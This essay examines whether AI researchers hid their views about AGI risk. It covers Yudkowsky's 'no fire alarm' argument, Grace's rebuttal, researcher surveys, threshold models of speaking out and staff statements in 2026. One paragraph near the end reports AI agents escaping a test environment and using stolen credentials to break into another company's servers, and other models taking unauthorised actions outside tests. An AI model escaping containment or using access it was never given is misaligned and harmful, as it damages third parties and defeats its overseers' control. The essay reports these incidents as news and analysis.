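In 2017 many people said it was too early to work on making AGI safe. Yudkowsky thought they were in effect waiting for a sign that would make it clear to everybody that it was time to start, and he argued that no such sign would appear.

Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to predict it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. People who know less than Wright or Fermi did tend to judge how far off a technology is by how hard it looks to them with current tools, but its arrival depends on what the best-informed people can do with future tools.

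Yudkowsky picked these examples because they are surprising, which gives them the same weakness as the stories about Rutherford. But he concedes that people also said "fifty years" when the right answer was fifty years. He argues that the remark carries little information, since experts who don't yet see how to do something will say it whether or not it is fifty years away.

He also describes a conference panel at which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two others stayed quiet. From the audience, he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative replies. One was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and the other was a score of 80% or more on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky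 concluded that the panel's confidence about AGI was not based on any model of progress and was partly a way of disowning hype.

The anecdote doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The least impressive thing a person considers impossible is, by definition, at the edge of what they are sure about, so anyone sensible would hesitate to name it. A parent may be quite sure that a toddler won't run a marathon next year but have no idea whether she will be able to skip. Still, the panellists had sounded sure of a date decades away and became much less sure when someone asked for a claim that could embarrass them within two years.

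Yudkowsky argued that milestones don't settle the matter either. Some people once thought that a computer would need something like general intelligence to win at chess. When Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, they learned something about AI, but also that chess was easier than they had supposed. The impressive tasks that AI does first will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so sceptics will always be able to reply, fairly, that the task was easier than it looked. Leading scientists had said they would be convinced that AGI was near if they could see how to build it, if their own work no longer felt difficult, or if they were struck by how clever the AI seemed. Yudkowsky thought these conditions would be met only when AGI was more or less finished, and he predicted that there would be "no fire alarm that is not an actual running AGI".

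He proposes a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. He asks them to imagine that everyone on Earth shared their probability and agreed on the right response. If acting would then feel easy, the probability wasn't what stopped them. The test is useful, but it doesn't isolate embarrassment, because some actions only work if others join in. A company might refuse to slow down alone but gladly do so with its competitors, even if it doesn't care how it looks.

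### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) replied at length in *Beyond fire alarms*. She agreed that being around others can distort how people respond to danger, but disputed most of the rest of the argument, beginning with its claims about fire alarms.

Alarms often fail to move groups. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among calm actors stayed put even though a smoke alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until a person in a warden's vest told them what to do, then moved quickly. When a Woolworths store in Manchester caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. Grace suspects that alarms mostly work by waking people up, by making an unbearable noise, or because a school or employer will make trouble for anyone who stays inside. Her evidence is anecdotal, and nobody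 wrote up the rerun. But even a few such cases weaken the idea that alarms work through common knowledge, because people who know that others sometimes ignore an alarm can't be certain that leaving will look sensible.

Grace thinks groups usually become concerned gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and says it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. She was once standing in a city square abroad with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang. The group remarked on it, joked about it and changed the subject, but she kept worrying and discreetly looked it up on her phone. She reads the jokes as a low-risk way to find out whether anyone else was worried. A serious answer would have made the group more concerned, but people kept joking and the concern faded.

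Public concerns have grown in a similar way. In the 1970s a few scientists objected to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, others disagreed, and the argument led to the Asilomar conference on the risks. After earlier work by smaller groups, the US National Academy of Sciences published a report in 1976 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and several countries then banned them. Grace knows of no single moment in either case when everybody saw that worry had become respectable. Each person who speaks makes it a little easier for the next person to do so, as in the calculation about shared blame for a false alarm.

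She also objects that the smoke experiment doesn't show why people stayed in their seats. In an earlier study by Darley and Latané, participants heard what sounded like someone having a seizure in another room. Those who thought they were the only witness reacted more than three times as fast as those who thought others could hear it too. The other supposed witnesses couldn't see what a participant did, so fear of looking foolish in front of them is a poor explanation for the delay.

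The students who ignored the smoke did not report any such fear either. They said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, several thought it was artificial smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. Grace doesn't fully trust these accounts, since people may not know why they stayed or may not want to admit it. But if the students were right about their own beliefs, they had unknowingly deferred to the calm around them, and would all have written "not a fire" on an anonymous ballot. If Yudkowsky is right, at least some would have written "fire".

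Grace adds that many things unrelated to fear feel equally hard to do around other people, such as wearing a cape, correcting a professor's equation, or leaving the room because hundred-dollar bills seem to be falling past the window. She suspects the cause is a more general reluctance to stand out. Walking out of a group can amount to asking it to follow, and it is humiliating if nobody does.

This is the most important part of her reply for AI forecasts. If people mainly fear looking frightened, their public statements will lean towards calm, but if they mainly fear standing out, their statements will lean towards what the people around them already think, whether that is a late date or an early one.

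Finally, the groups may have been right to be calmer, although the argument for this is weak in their case. There was no fire, and people on their own may be too jumpy. Three people can also notice more than one, so it can make sense for each to take reassurance from the others. An experimenter can't properly test whether groups are right to be calmer without putting some of them in real danger. But none of the three students in these groups had investigated the smoke, so their calm was almost no evidence that it was safe. Grace also reports that students on their own took a median of less than five seconds to notice the smoke, while the first person to notice it in a group took 20. Latané and Darley's explanation was that people in company keep their eyes on their work to avoid seeming to stare. If so, the groups started with less information than the students on their own.

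Grace thinks the pressures against showing concern are probably somewhat stronger than the pressures to show it, and she ends her essay with remedies.

### Who was right, now that concern is public?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. One of them, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In September, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). Many people would not have taken a paper with that title seriously in 2010.

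Individual researchers have also stated their expectations publicly. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and calls this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The week he joined OpenAI's board, Paul Christiano, whose forecasts many forum users were following in 2022, said he feared a rapid cycle of AI self-improvement, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

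Grace has been closer to the truth about how concern spreads. It spread before there was an AI that everyone accepts as AGI, after a series of smaller events that included Musk's and Hawking's remarks in 2014, the release of ChatGPT, and the public statements of 2023. Yudkowsky had expected the heads of prestigious research groups to keep writing articles against such fears until the very end. Some may, but the chief scientist of OpenAI signed the July statement.

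Yudkowsky's narrower claim has held up better. No event has settled the question, and people who are free to discuss the danger still disagree about it. In interviews in August and September 2025, 20 of 25 leading researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed that AI might come to improve itself, but disagreed about when this might happen and what governments should do.

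He also qualified his prediction, writing that the signs might become so blatant shortly before the end that people would feel able to say AGI was perhaps ten years off. If AGI arrives in 2028, the openness of 2026 will fit that description fairly well, because people will have felt safe talking about it only when little time was left. If it arrives in 2045, concern will have been respectable for about twenty years beforehand, and his prediction will have failed. Grace suspected that a coordinated response to AI would come too late, so the two disagreed less about the outcome than about how groups reach it.

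### Seven ways of changing the subject

The smoke experiment is only an analogy for the researchers' behaviour. In 2022 Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, tried to describe that behaviour directly, in reply to a suggestion that nobody had explained the risks of AGI clearly enough. He thought there were plenty of explanations, and that news about AGI spread slowly because researchers who changed their minds seldom told their colleagues. In his view, they did not want to sound weird, and colleagues might take the subject as an attack on the field. He also thought scientists were unused to forecasting technology, or to holding back research because of its distant consequences.

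Bensinger thought researchers were torn between playing AI up, so that their work sounded important, and playing it down, so that they sounded serious. The table lists the seven ways he thought they had found to resolve this conflict. The right-hand column, which is not his, gives a sincere reason someone might have for the same behaviour.

| What Bensinger saw researchers do | A sincere reason for doing it |
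|---|---|
| Turn their attention elsewhere | They have other work and no view on AGI |
| Argue about whether "AGI" is the right term | Definitions do change the forecasts |
| Stay vague, or talk about normal goals such as curing cancer | They can't honestly be more precise |
| Say the huge effects will come "someday" | Their range of plausible dates is very wide |
| Say the effects will come gradually | They expect businesses to adopt AI slowly |
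| Say that predicting the future is not a scientist's job | They know that building AI is not the same skill as forecasting it |
| Call the whole subject irresponsible speculation | They remember what earlier predictions did to the field |

The list is hard to refute because nearly every possible answer counts as avoidance. Bensinger knew many AI researchers, but he also worked for an organisation whose purpose was to get them to take AGI more seriously.

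His strongest observation is about sceptics. People who had thought the question through and concluded that AGI was a century away could be expected to give their reasons. In his experience most didn't, and they treated even an argument for a late date as improper speculation. That looks more like a taboo than a disagreement. But people who had never formed a view would naturally behave the same way, and one reader of his post thought this was the usual case. In this reader's experience of a large technology company, machine-learning staff were so absorbed in practical problems that they had neither the capacity nor the incentive to develop their own ideas about the more distant future. Such people have no expectations to withhold and, if asked for a date, would have to make one up on the spot. This might help to explain why small changes of wording shift the answers in AI surveys by decades.

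### Did researchers misjudge one another?

A survey can test for pluralistic ignorance by asking people what they think and what they believe their colleagues think. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports such a survey, conducted in May and June 2022, of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed what percentage of active researchers in the field would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. The survey counted 327 people as active researchers because they had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

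| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Hiding authors' names during review is worth restricting early circulation of papers | 63% | 51% |
| A model trained only on text could in some sense understand language | 51% | 49% |
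| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | close to the actual split |

The error about scaling was the largest in the survey. Although 83% of respondents rejected the idea, the average respondent thought that only about 53% did. This comes close to pluralistic ignorance but doesn't strictly qualify, since the average guess still gave the sceptics a slim majority. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of recent large models did not reflect what most researchers believed. The gap on dubious research is similar, and they think that critics of the field's standards may be less likely to speak up in public.

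Respondents were about right in their guesses on AGI, since they knew that their colleagues were divided. That counts against the simplest version of the workshop story, in which everyone privately takes AGI seriously and wrongly thinks they are alone. The survey could evidently have detected such a mistake, because it showed the same respondents misjudging their colleagues' views on scaling.

Researchers could still have kept quiet for fear of the reaction. If 42% of a field think AGI should not be a priority, there is a 93% chance that a hiring committee of five people drawn at random from that field includes at least one who thinks so. A candidate who already knows the exact figures has a reason to avoid the subject, and publishing them would not change that.

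The AGI question also didn't cover timelines. Someone who thinks AGI deserves attention could give it a 2% or a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, and respondents neither gave such estimates nor guessed their colleagues'. So the survey doesn't rule out that researchers misjudge their colleagues' timelines. It also didn't define AGI or compare what people believed with what they said in public. The wide bands hide small errors too, since a guess anywhere from 40% to 60% counted as 50%.

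The sample is another weakness. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the researchers who qualified. About 58% of them were from the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association, and Twitter was the most common way they had heard of the survey. People who follow the field's arguments online may know better than most that it is divided over AGI, but they may also hear more from enthusiasts for scaling. The 5% of respondents who were "completely confident" in their guesses about colleagues made the largest errors of any group.

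Correcting the misperception about scaling might not have improved anyone's forecasts, because revealing a majority view makes it easier to defer to, and the majority can be wrong. Five months after the survey closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and much larger models have since solved many of the problems that NLP researchers were working on. New training methods also contributed, so the statement about scaling alone is still debatable. But a researcher who had learned in 2022 that 83% of her colleagues rejected it, and had shifted her view towards theirs, would probably have been more surprised by what came next.

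### What researchers think now

Many respondents in 2022 were already willing to report serious concern anonymously. Of those who took a side, 36% thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Several who disagreed objected to the comparison with nuclear war and said they would have accepted a milder statement. In Field's more recent survey, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

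Such surveys can be skewed by who chooses to answer. Half of the respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave a probability of at least 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association whose 1984 meeting McDermott spoke at, was one of roughly 20,000 people invited. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the viewpoint of people who already saw AI as an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

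About one in seven of those invited replied. If half of those invited shared Dietterich's objection and were a third as likely to take part as everyone else, they would make up only a quarter of respondents. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which is reassuring about the make-up of the sample, but nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think. Silence can therefore distort an anonymous survey too, and here the missing answers would come from the less worried.

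Another survey, covered by Tech Brew (2025), asked AI researchers about their attitudes instead of their predictions. The researchers who ran it expected AI researchers to differ markedly from the public but found surprising agreement, especially about which risks matter most. They complained that the wide range of views in the field was being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", some of whom lead AI companies. On this account, most researchers' main problem has been getting heard, so making it less embarrassing to speak would not help them much.

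The latest figures suggest that worry is widespread. Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November 2026, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Without knowing the sample size and how respondents were recruited, we can't generalise that result to the whole field. "Slowing or stopping" also covers everything from a few weeks of extra testing to a permanent ban.

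Even if most researchers want a slowdown, they may not know that they are the majority. Those who work among enthusiasts may think their view is unusual. Others may have seen so many open letters that they overestimate how many colleagues agree with them, much as language researchers in 2022 overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in scaling.

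## What happened when AI company staff spoke out in 2026?

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Within a day, several people still working at leading AI companies had publicly agreed with him. To many observers it seemed that staff had believed this for years and finally felt able to say so. If so, this is the clearest case so far of AI researchers hiding their expectations. But company leaders had acknowledged the danger in 2023, and people had found new reasons to worry in the summer of 2026.

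### How one person can keep eight others quiet

Preference falsification means publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term and used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. People who disliked their governments had pretended to support them, so nobody could tell how many others would join a protest. Strictly speaking, the term applies to an employee who tells a journalist that the risks of AI are manageable but tells a friend that she is terrified, and not to one who says nothing about the risks.

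Kuran built on a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978. In it, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten colleagues privately share a worry, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the first person would still speak, but the other nine would stay silent because each needs at least two others to speak first. Granovetter used the example of a riot and pointed out that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a single troublemaker.

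The earlier model of blame shows how little the two groups' opinions need to differ. Suppose again that a lone false alarm costs a forecaster four times as much as a missed warning, and that everyone who gives the same warning shares the embarrassment equally. If *k* colleagues have already spoken, she should join them once her probability reaches

4 / (*k* + 5).

Someone who puts the chance at 80% will speak first, someone at 50% will speak only after three colleagues have, and someone at 20% only after fifteen have. The thresholds correspond to private estimates that average about 47% in the group where all ten speak and about 46% in the group where only one does. An anonymous ballot would show almost no difference between the groups, but outsiders would hear warnings from all ten members of the first and only from the most worried member of the second.

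The same formula explains why a wave of public statements is hard to interpret. If a frightening event raises a forecaster's own estimate from 20% to 40%, the number of colleagues she needs before she speaks falls from fifteen to five. The event has the same effect as ten more colleagues, so an observer who sees only that she has spoken can't tell whether the event or her colleagues prompted her.

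### From July to September

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* made it easy to speak out because many people could do so together, without anyone having to go first. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Its 1,171 signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman wrote that signing would help establish common knowledge, by which he meant knowledge that the companies might need to coordinate, since none of them wanted to slow down alone.

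An employee risks little by signing a statement that her chief executive has signed. In some teams, refusing may have been more awkward than signing, so a few people may have signed without privately agreeing. The statement was also mildly worded and didn't mention extinction or give probabilities.

Jacob Coxon went much further on 8 September, when he announced his resignation in a series of posts on X and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Coxon, 27, had spent about three years at the two companies, first OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he did not call it fake. He said colleagues who saw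 the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

He wrote that those building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His most relevant claim for preference falsification was that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. The table shows how soon after that post four employees responded, using the times in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

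| Time after Coxon's post | Who | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 23 minutes | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead | A chance of over 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade |
| 4 hours 38 minutes | Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | No probability of extinction, but humanity will need luck to avoid a bad outcome |
| 16 hours 11 minutes | Anna Wang, Anthropic, formerly Google DeepMind | The worry is common among colleagues |
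| 21 hours 20 minutes | Drake Thomas, Anthropic | He would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival |

Hubinger works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said Coxon was right about what many researchers believed.

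Company leaders followed within days. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, and promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Grech (2026) reports in *Dario Is Right* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and made the same promise, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. They differed on the remedy, as Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary.

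President Trump rejected the idea of pacing, and on 14 September called its whole premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech noted three days later that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the idea since. Three days is too short to prove that they were afraid to, but executives also have audiences whose disapproval can hurt them.

### Had they been hiding it?

The belief that AI might cause human extinction was already public. In May 2023, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the leaders of the other major AI companies joined Hinton and Bengio in signing a one-sentence statement on extinction, according to a history quoted in the forum post *williamkiely's shortform*. In the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, and at 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Nolan notes that the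 second figure is close to Hubinger's. The companies had also openly hired people to work on the risk for years. Turner said that preventing such a catastrophe had been his day job.

Others had already resigned with similar warnings. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) compares the attention they received. Leike's announcement reached about 6 million views and Sharma's about 1 million, while Coxon's first post had 169 million by 13 September. In paddo's view, the difference was that current staff stayed silent after the earlier resignations, whereas this time senior people confirmed what Coxon had said. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the result a preference cascade, in which each person who speaks honestly makes it easier for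 the next to do so.

The replies give some support for this. Wolfe was answering Hubinger's post, not Coxon's. Hubinger's post had drawn about 40 million views by the time Zeteo collected it, compared with 24 million for the Coxon post that Hubinger was answering. So Hubinger may have been the person with a threshold of 1, whose decision determines whether anyone else follows. But nobody knows whether Wang, Thomas and the others would have spoken without him, and both Wang and Turner were responding directly to Coxon.

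Coxon's claim about softened language is harder to check, because there are no transcripts of what executives say in private. The best evidence is the contrast between Anthropic's official statements that week and what its employees said on their own behalf. The company told CBS that its safeguards were some of the strongest in the industry, while the person leading its alignment research wrote that it had no plan for superintelligence. Both statements can be true, and a press office is supposed to sound reassuring. Still, someone who read only the official statement would have had a very different impression of what Anthropic's researchers expected.

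If staff were holding back, they were mainly holding back from outsiders. Wang called the worry common among colleagues, and Marks thought it increased with seniority. On their accounts, a frightened junior researcher at Anthropic would not have thought she was alone and would have had little reason to hide her fear from her boss. So pluralistic ignorance poorly describes what was happening inside the company. People can know that their colleagues agree with them and still not want to be the one who says so publicly.

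The replies are also weak evidence of how many employees agree. Zeteo's list had nine names, including Coxon's. If a company had 2,000 researchers and only 5% of them thought AI was likely enough to kill everyone to be worth a public warning, that would still be 100 people, more than enough to produce every reply on the list. Several of those who replied also worked on safety, which attracts people who are already worried.

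People who thought Coxon was wrong also had reasons to keep quiet. Contradicting him would have meant publicly disagreeing with Hubinger and, a few days later, with Amodei, and might have looked complacent if anything went wrong. The absence of senior dissent, which paddo treats as confirmation, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In the threshold model, a group of sceptics can stay silent for the same reason as a group of worriers.

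Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI companies, thought the extinction scenario was a fantasy but accepted Coxon as a witness to how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that such thinking was presumably common there but not universal. That seems about right, but it would be a mistake to assume the whole field thinks this way. A University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and the results suggest that extinction is not their main concern, according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

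Even the people who agreed with one another did not all make the same claim. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is compatible with almost any probability. Hubinger called him correct but put the risk at more than 10% over the next ten years. Combining the two posts into "a 10% chance by 2030" would attribute to both men a forecast that neither made. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years, about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, though Hubinger did not say it was spread evenly.

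### Publicity, imitation and new evidence

Some sceptics thought the whole episode was staged. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and three accounts that campaign on AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. As paddo says, that points to a press embargo, in which journalists receive a story early and agree when to publish it. Such planning can explain part of the enormous audience, but it doesn't show that Coxon was insincere. It is also compatible with a preference cascade, since anyone who understands thresholds will try to get the first speaker noticed.

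A related suspicion is that warnings of extinction are advertising, because they imply that the product is extraordinarily powerful. This fits Coxon poorly. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still had equity in OpenAI, but the temporary ban he suggested was unlikely to raise its price. The suspicion fits those who stayed better, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, and it has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety. Even so, saying "we have no plan" seems unlikely to attract investors.

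Imitation is a more serious possibility. The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026) describes a student prank by its author and some friends, who walked into a crowded computer room and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. People screamed, pulled out cables and ran, and the pranksters could not calm them down. Hamiel's *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026) applies a similar idea to the AI companies, arguing that their culture draws people into believing in extinction.

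It is hard to believe that Hubinger, who had worked on the problem professionally, formed his estimate in the 83 minutes after reading Coxon's post, so a computer-room panic is a poor model for his reply. Slower imitation is much more plausible. People at these companies hear the same arguments from the same colleagues for years, and their public estimates tend to cluster around 10%. Geoffrey Hinton called that figure reasonable on the BBC the day after Coxon resigned. If staff took the 10% figure from one another, their views would be sincere, long held and partly hidden, but not independent. Wolfe did not borrow an estimate, since he said he didn't know what his probability of extinction was.

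Finally, some people had changed their minds, or at least said they were surprised. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions outside their tests. Marks cited such incidents in his reply to Coxon. Matthew Rahtz, who had evaluated AI capabilities at Google for three years, wrote beside his signature on the July statement that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock". Stephanie Chan, another Google researcher, wrote that progress kept surprising her however often she revised her predictions.

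If Rahtz had been asked for a forecast in 2024, he would presumably have given a calmer one and meant it, so his change in 2026 was at least partly a change of belief. Hubinger's "we really do earnestly believe" suggests instead that he was confirming an old view. Such statements also need some caution. Kuran noticed that after a revolution, people who had been content with the old government have a reason to claim that they had always opposed it. An employee who became worried in August may likewise say she has been worried for years rather than admit that she missed something.

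Dated private forecasts would settle much of this. If employees had anonymously recorded their probabilities in May and again in October, a rise would suggest that they had learned something, while no change would suggest that they had only become more willing to speak. Without such a record, the most plausible reading is that a group of mostly safety-minded staff became more willing to speak bluntly and give numbers about a danger their employers had acknowledged in general terms, and that the summer's incidents also made them and others more worried. There is much less reason to think that most AI researchers had been hiding a belief that extinction was likely.

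### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day.

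OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why it fired them. In the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

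OpenAI said an investigation had found that the dismissed staff "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly which information was involved, so outsiders can't judge who is right. A company may keep such details private for good reasons or to avoid explaining itself.

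The researchers worried most about the people who remained. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), they wrote that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They knew those colleagues well, but they were also in a dispute with the company, and nobody has measured whether staff became quieter. A chilling effect depends on what employees believe. Even if OpenAI's grounds were fully justified, staff who thought otherwise would become more careful. Vagueness probably makes this worse, because people who don't know exactly what was forbidden will avoid anything close to it.

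Dismissal also differs from embarrassment in that colleagues can't share it. In the blame model, a forecaster who puts the chance of an event at 20% will eventually speak if enough colleagues do, because they share the embarrassment of a false alarm. Suppose her employer will also punish her for speaking, whether or not she turns out to be right, and that the punishment is half as bad as a missed warning. She will then stay silent unless her own probability is above 50%, however many colleagues speak first. An employer can therefore stop a cascade that ridicule would only delay, unless so many people speak that it can't practically punish them all or the law protects them.

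That calculation overstates the danger of stating a forecast at OpenAI, since the company did not accuse the three of making one. Its chief scientist and chief research officer had signed the July statement, and Wolfe had called the pace of progress terrifying in September while working there. Staff could reasonably conclude that expressing general worries is safe but discussing details with outsiders is risky. If they did, the public would still hear their probabilities but learn less about the evidence behind them. Outsiders would then have little choice but to defer to the staff or ignore them.

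### A poll about silence

A poll published later in October suggested that silence about concerns was widespread. In *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Fear that the industry would blacklist them was cited by 42%, and fear of losing equity by 40%.

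The poll deserves little weight for now. The marketing firm Movchan Agency ran it, and a striking percentage is good publicity for such a firm. Readers would need to know how many people answered, how the agency found them and whom it counted as an AI worker before applying the 82% to the industry. The term might cover both a researcher training the largest models and a salesperson at a chatbot company.

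The question was also very broad. The 82% would include both someone who once decided not to mention that a product demonstration exaggerated a chatbot's accuracy and someone who hid a belief that AI might kill everyone. Most people in any industry can probably remember a meeting where they chose not to raise a problem. To show that AI companies are unusual, the agency would have had to ask workers elsewhere the same question. And because respondents could be thinking of a meeting from years ago, their answers can't show whether OpenAI's staff became quieter after the dismissals.

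## Do social pressures also favour alarming or confident AI forecasts?

People can also gain money, publicity and the approval of colleagues by saying that AGI is close, or that it will probably be deadly. So some of what sounds like candour after years of silence may be another kind of conformity. There is reasonable evidence that company leaders predict faster progress than most experts do, but claims about pressure inside the communities most worried about AI rest mainly on argument.

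### Who gains from an early date?

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued that funding for AI research pushes forecasts towards early dates. Anyone asking for a large sum has to claim that the project could be worth it, and an AI project is worth more if powerful AI could be built soon. Her main example was the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that a project of his would simulate a human brain within ten years. His Human Brain Project later won promises of more than a billion euros but produced no such simulation.

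Fear of a rival can have the same effect. Researchers who say a competitor is about to build AGI have a reason to ask for money and to keep their arguments private, where outsiders can't check them.

Taylor also thought the field punished critics. In 2018 Gary Marcus shared an article in which Yoshua Bengio seemed to accept some of Marcus's long-standing criticisms of deep learning. Other researchers replied that everybody already knew this, that Marcus should propose an alternative, or that he should take his complaints to the field and not to the press. Taylor pointed out that if critics must propose an alternative, the only acceptable way to criticise a plan for building AGI is to offer another one.

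This episode supports Taylor's argument less well than it seems to. Zachary Lipton, whom she quoted, replied that he was more sceptical about near-term AGI than Marcus was. Yann LeCun, whom she also quoted, was telling the public that truly intelligent machines were very far off. Some of the annoyance was about Marcus claiming credit for views that others in the field already held. Taylor added a note that she was accusing these critics only of following norms that helped claims about early dates survive, not of promoting those claims.

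Other readers used Taylor's reasoning to argue for the opposite bias. The memory of the AI winters gave researchers a reason to sound sceptical. One reader thought an equally persuasive essay could "prove" a bias towards late dates. Taylor's supporters could answer that non-profits and universities also gain from alarm, because people who fear a new technology will pay for advice about it. A list of incentives doesn't show their net effect on forecasts.

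An incentive to make a claim does not make the claim false. Suppose that 90% of company founders who privately expect AGI within ten years say so in public, and that 60% of those who don't expect it make the same claim. A founder who believes the claim is then only 1.5 times as likely to make it as one who doesn't. A listener who thought there was a 20% chance that a founder expected AGI that soon should raise it to 27% after hearing the claim. If every founder made the claim regardless of belief, the listener should stay at 20%, but would have no reason to conclude that AGI is far away. Six years after Taylor's essay, one participant in the discussion wrote that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right about its direction, whatever their motives.

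### Company leaders and other experts

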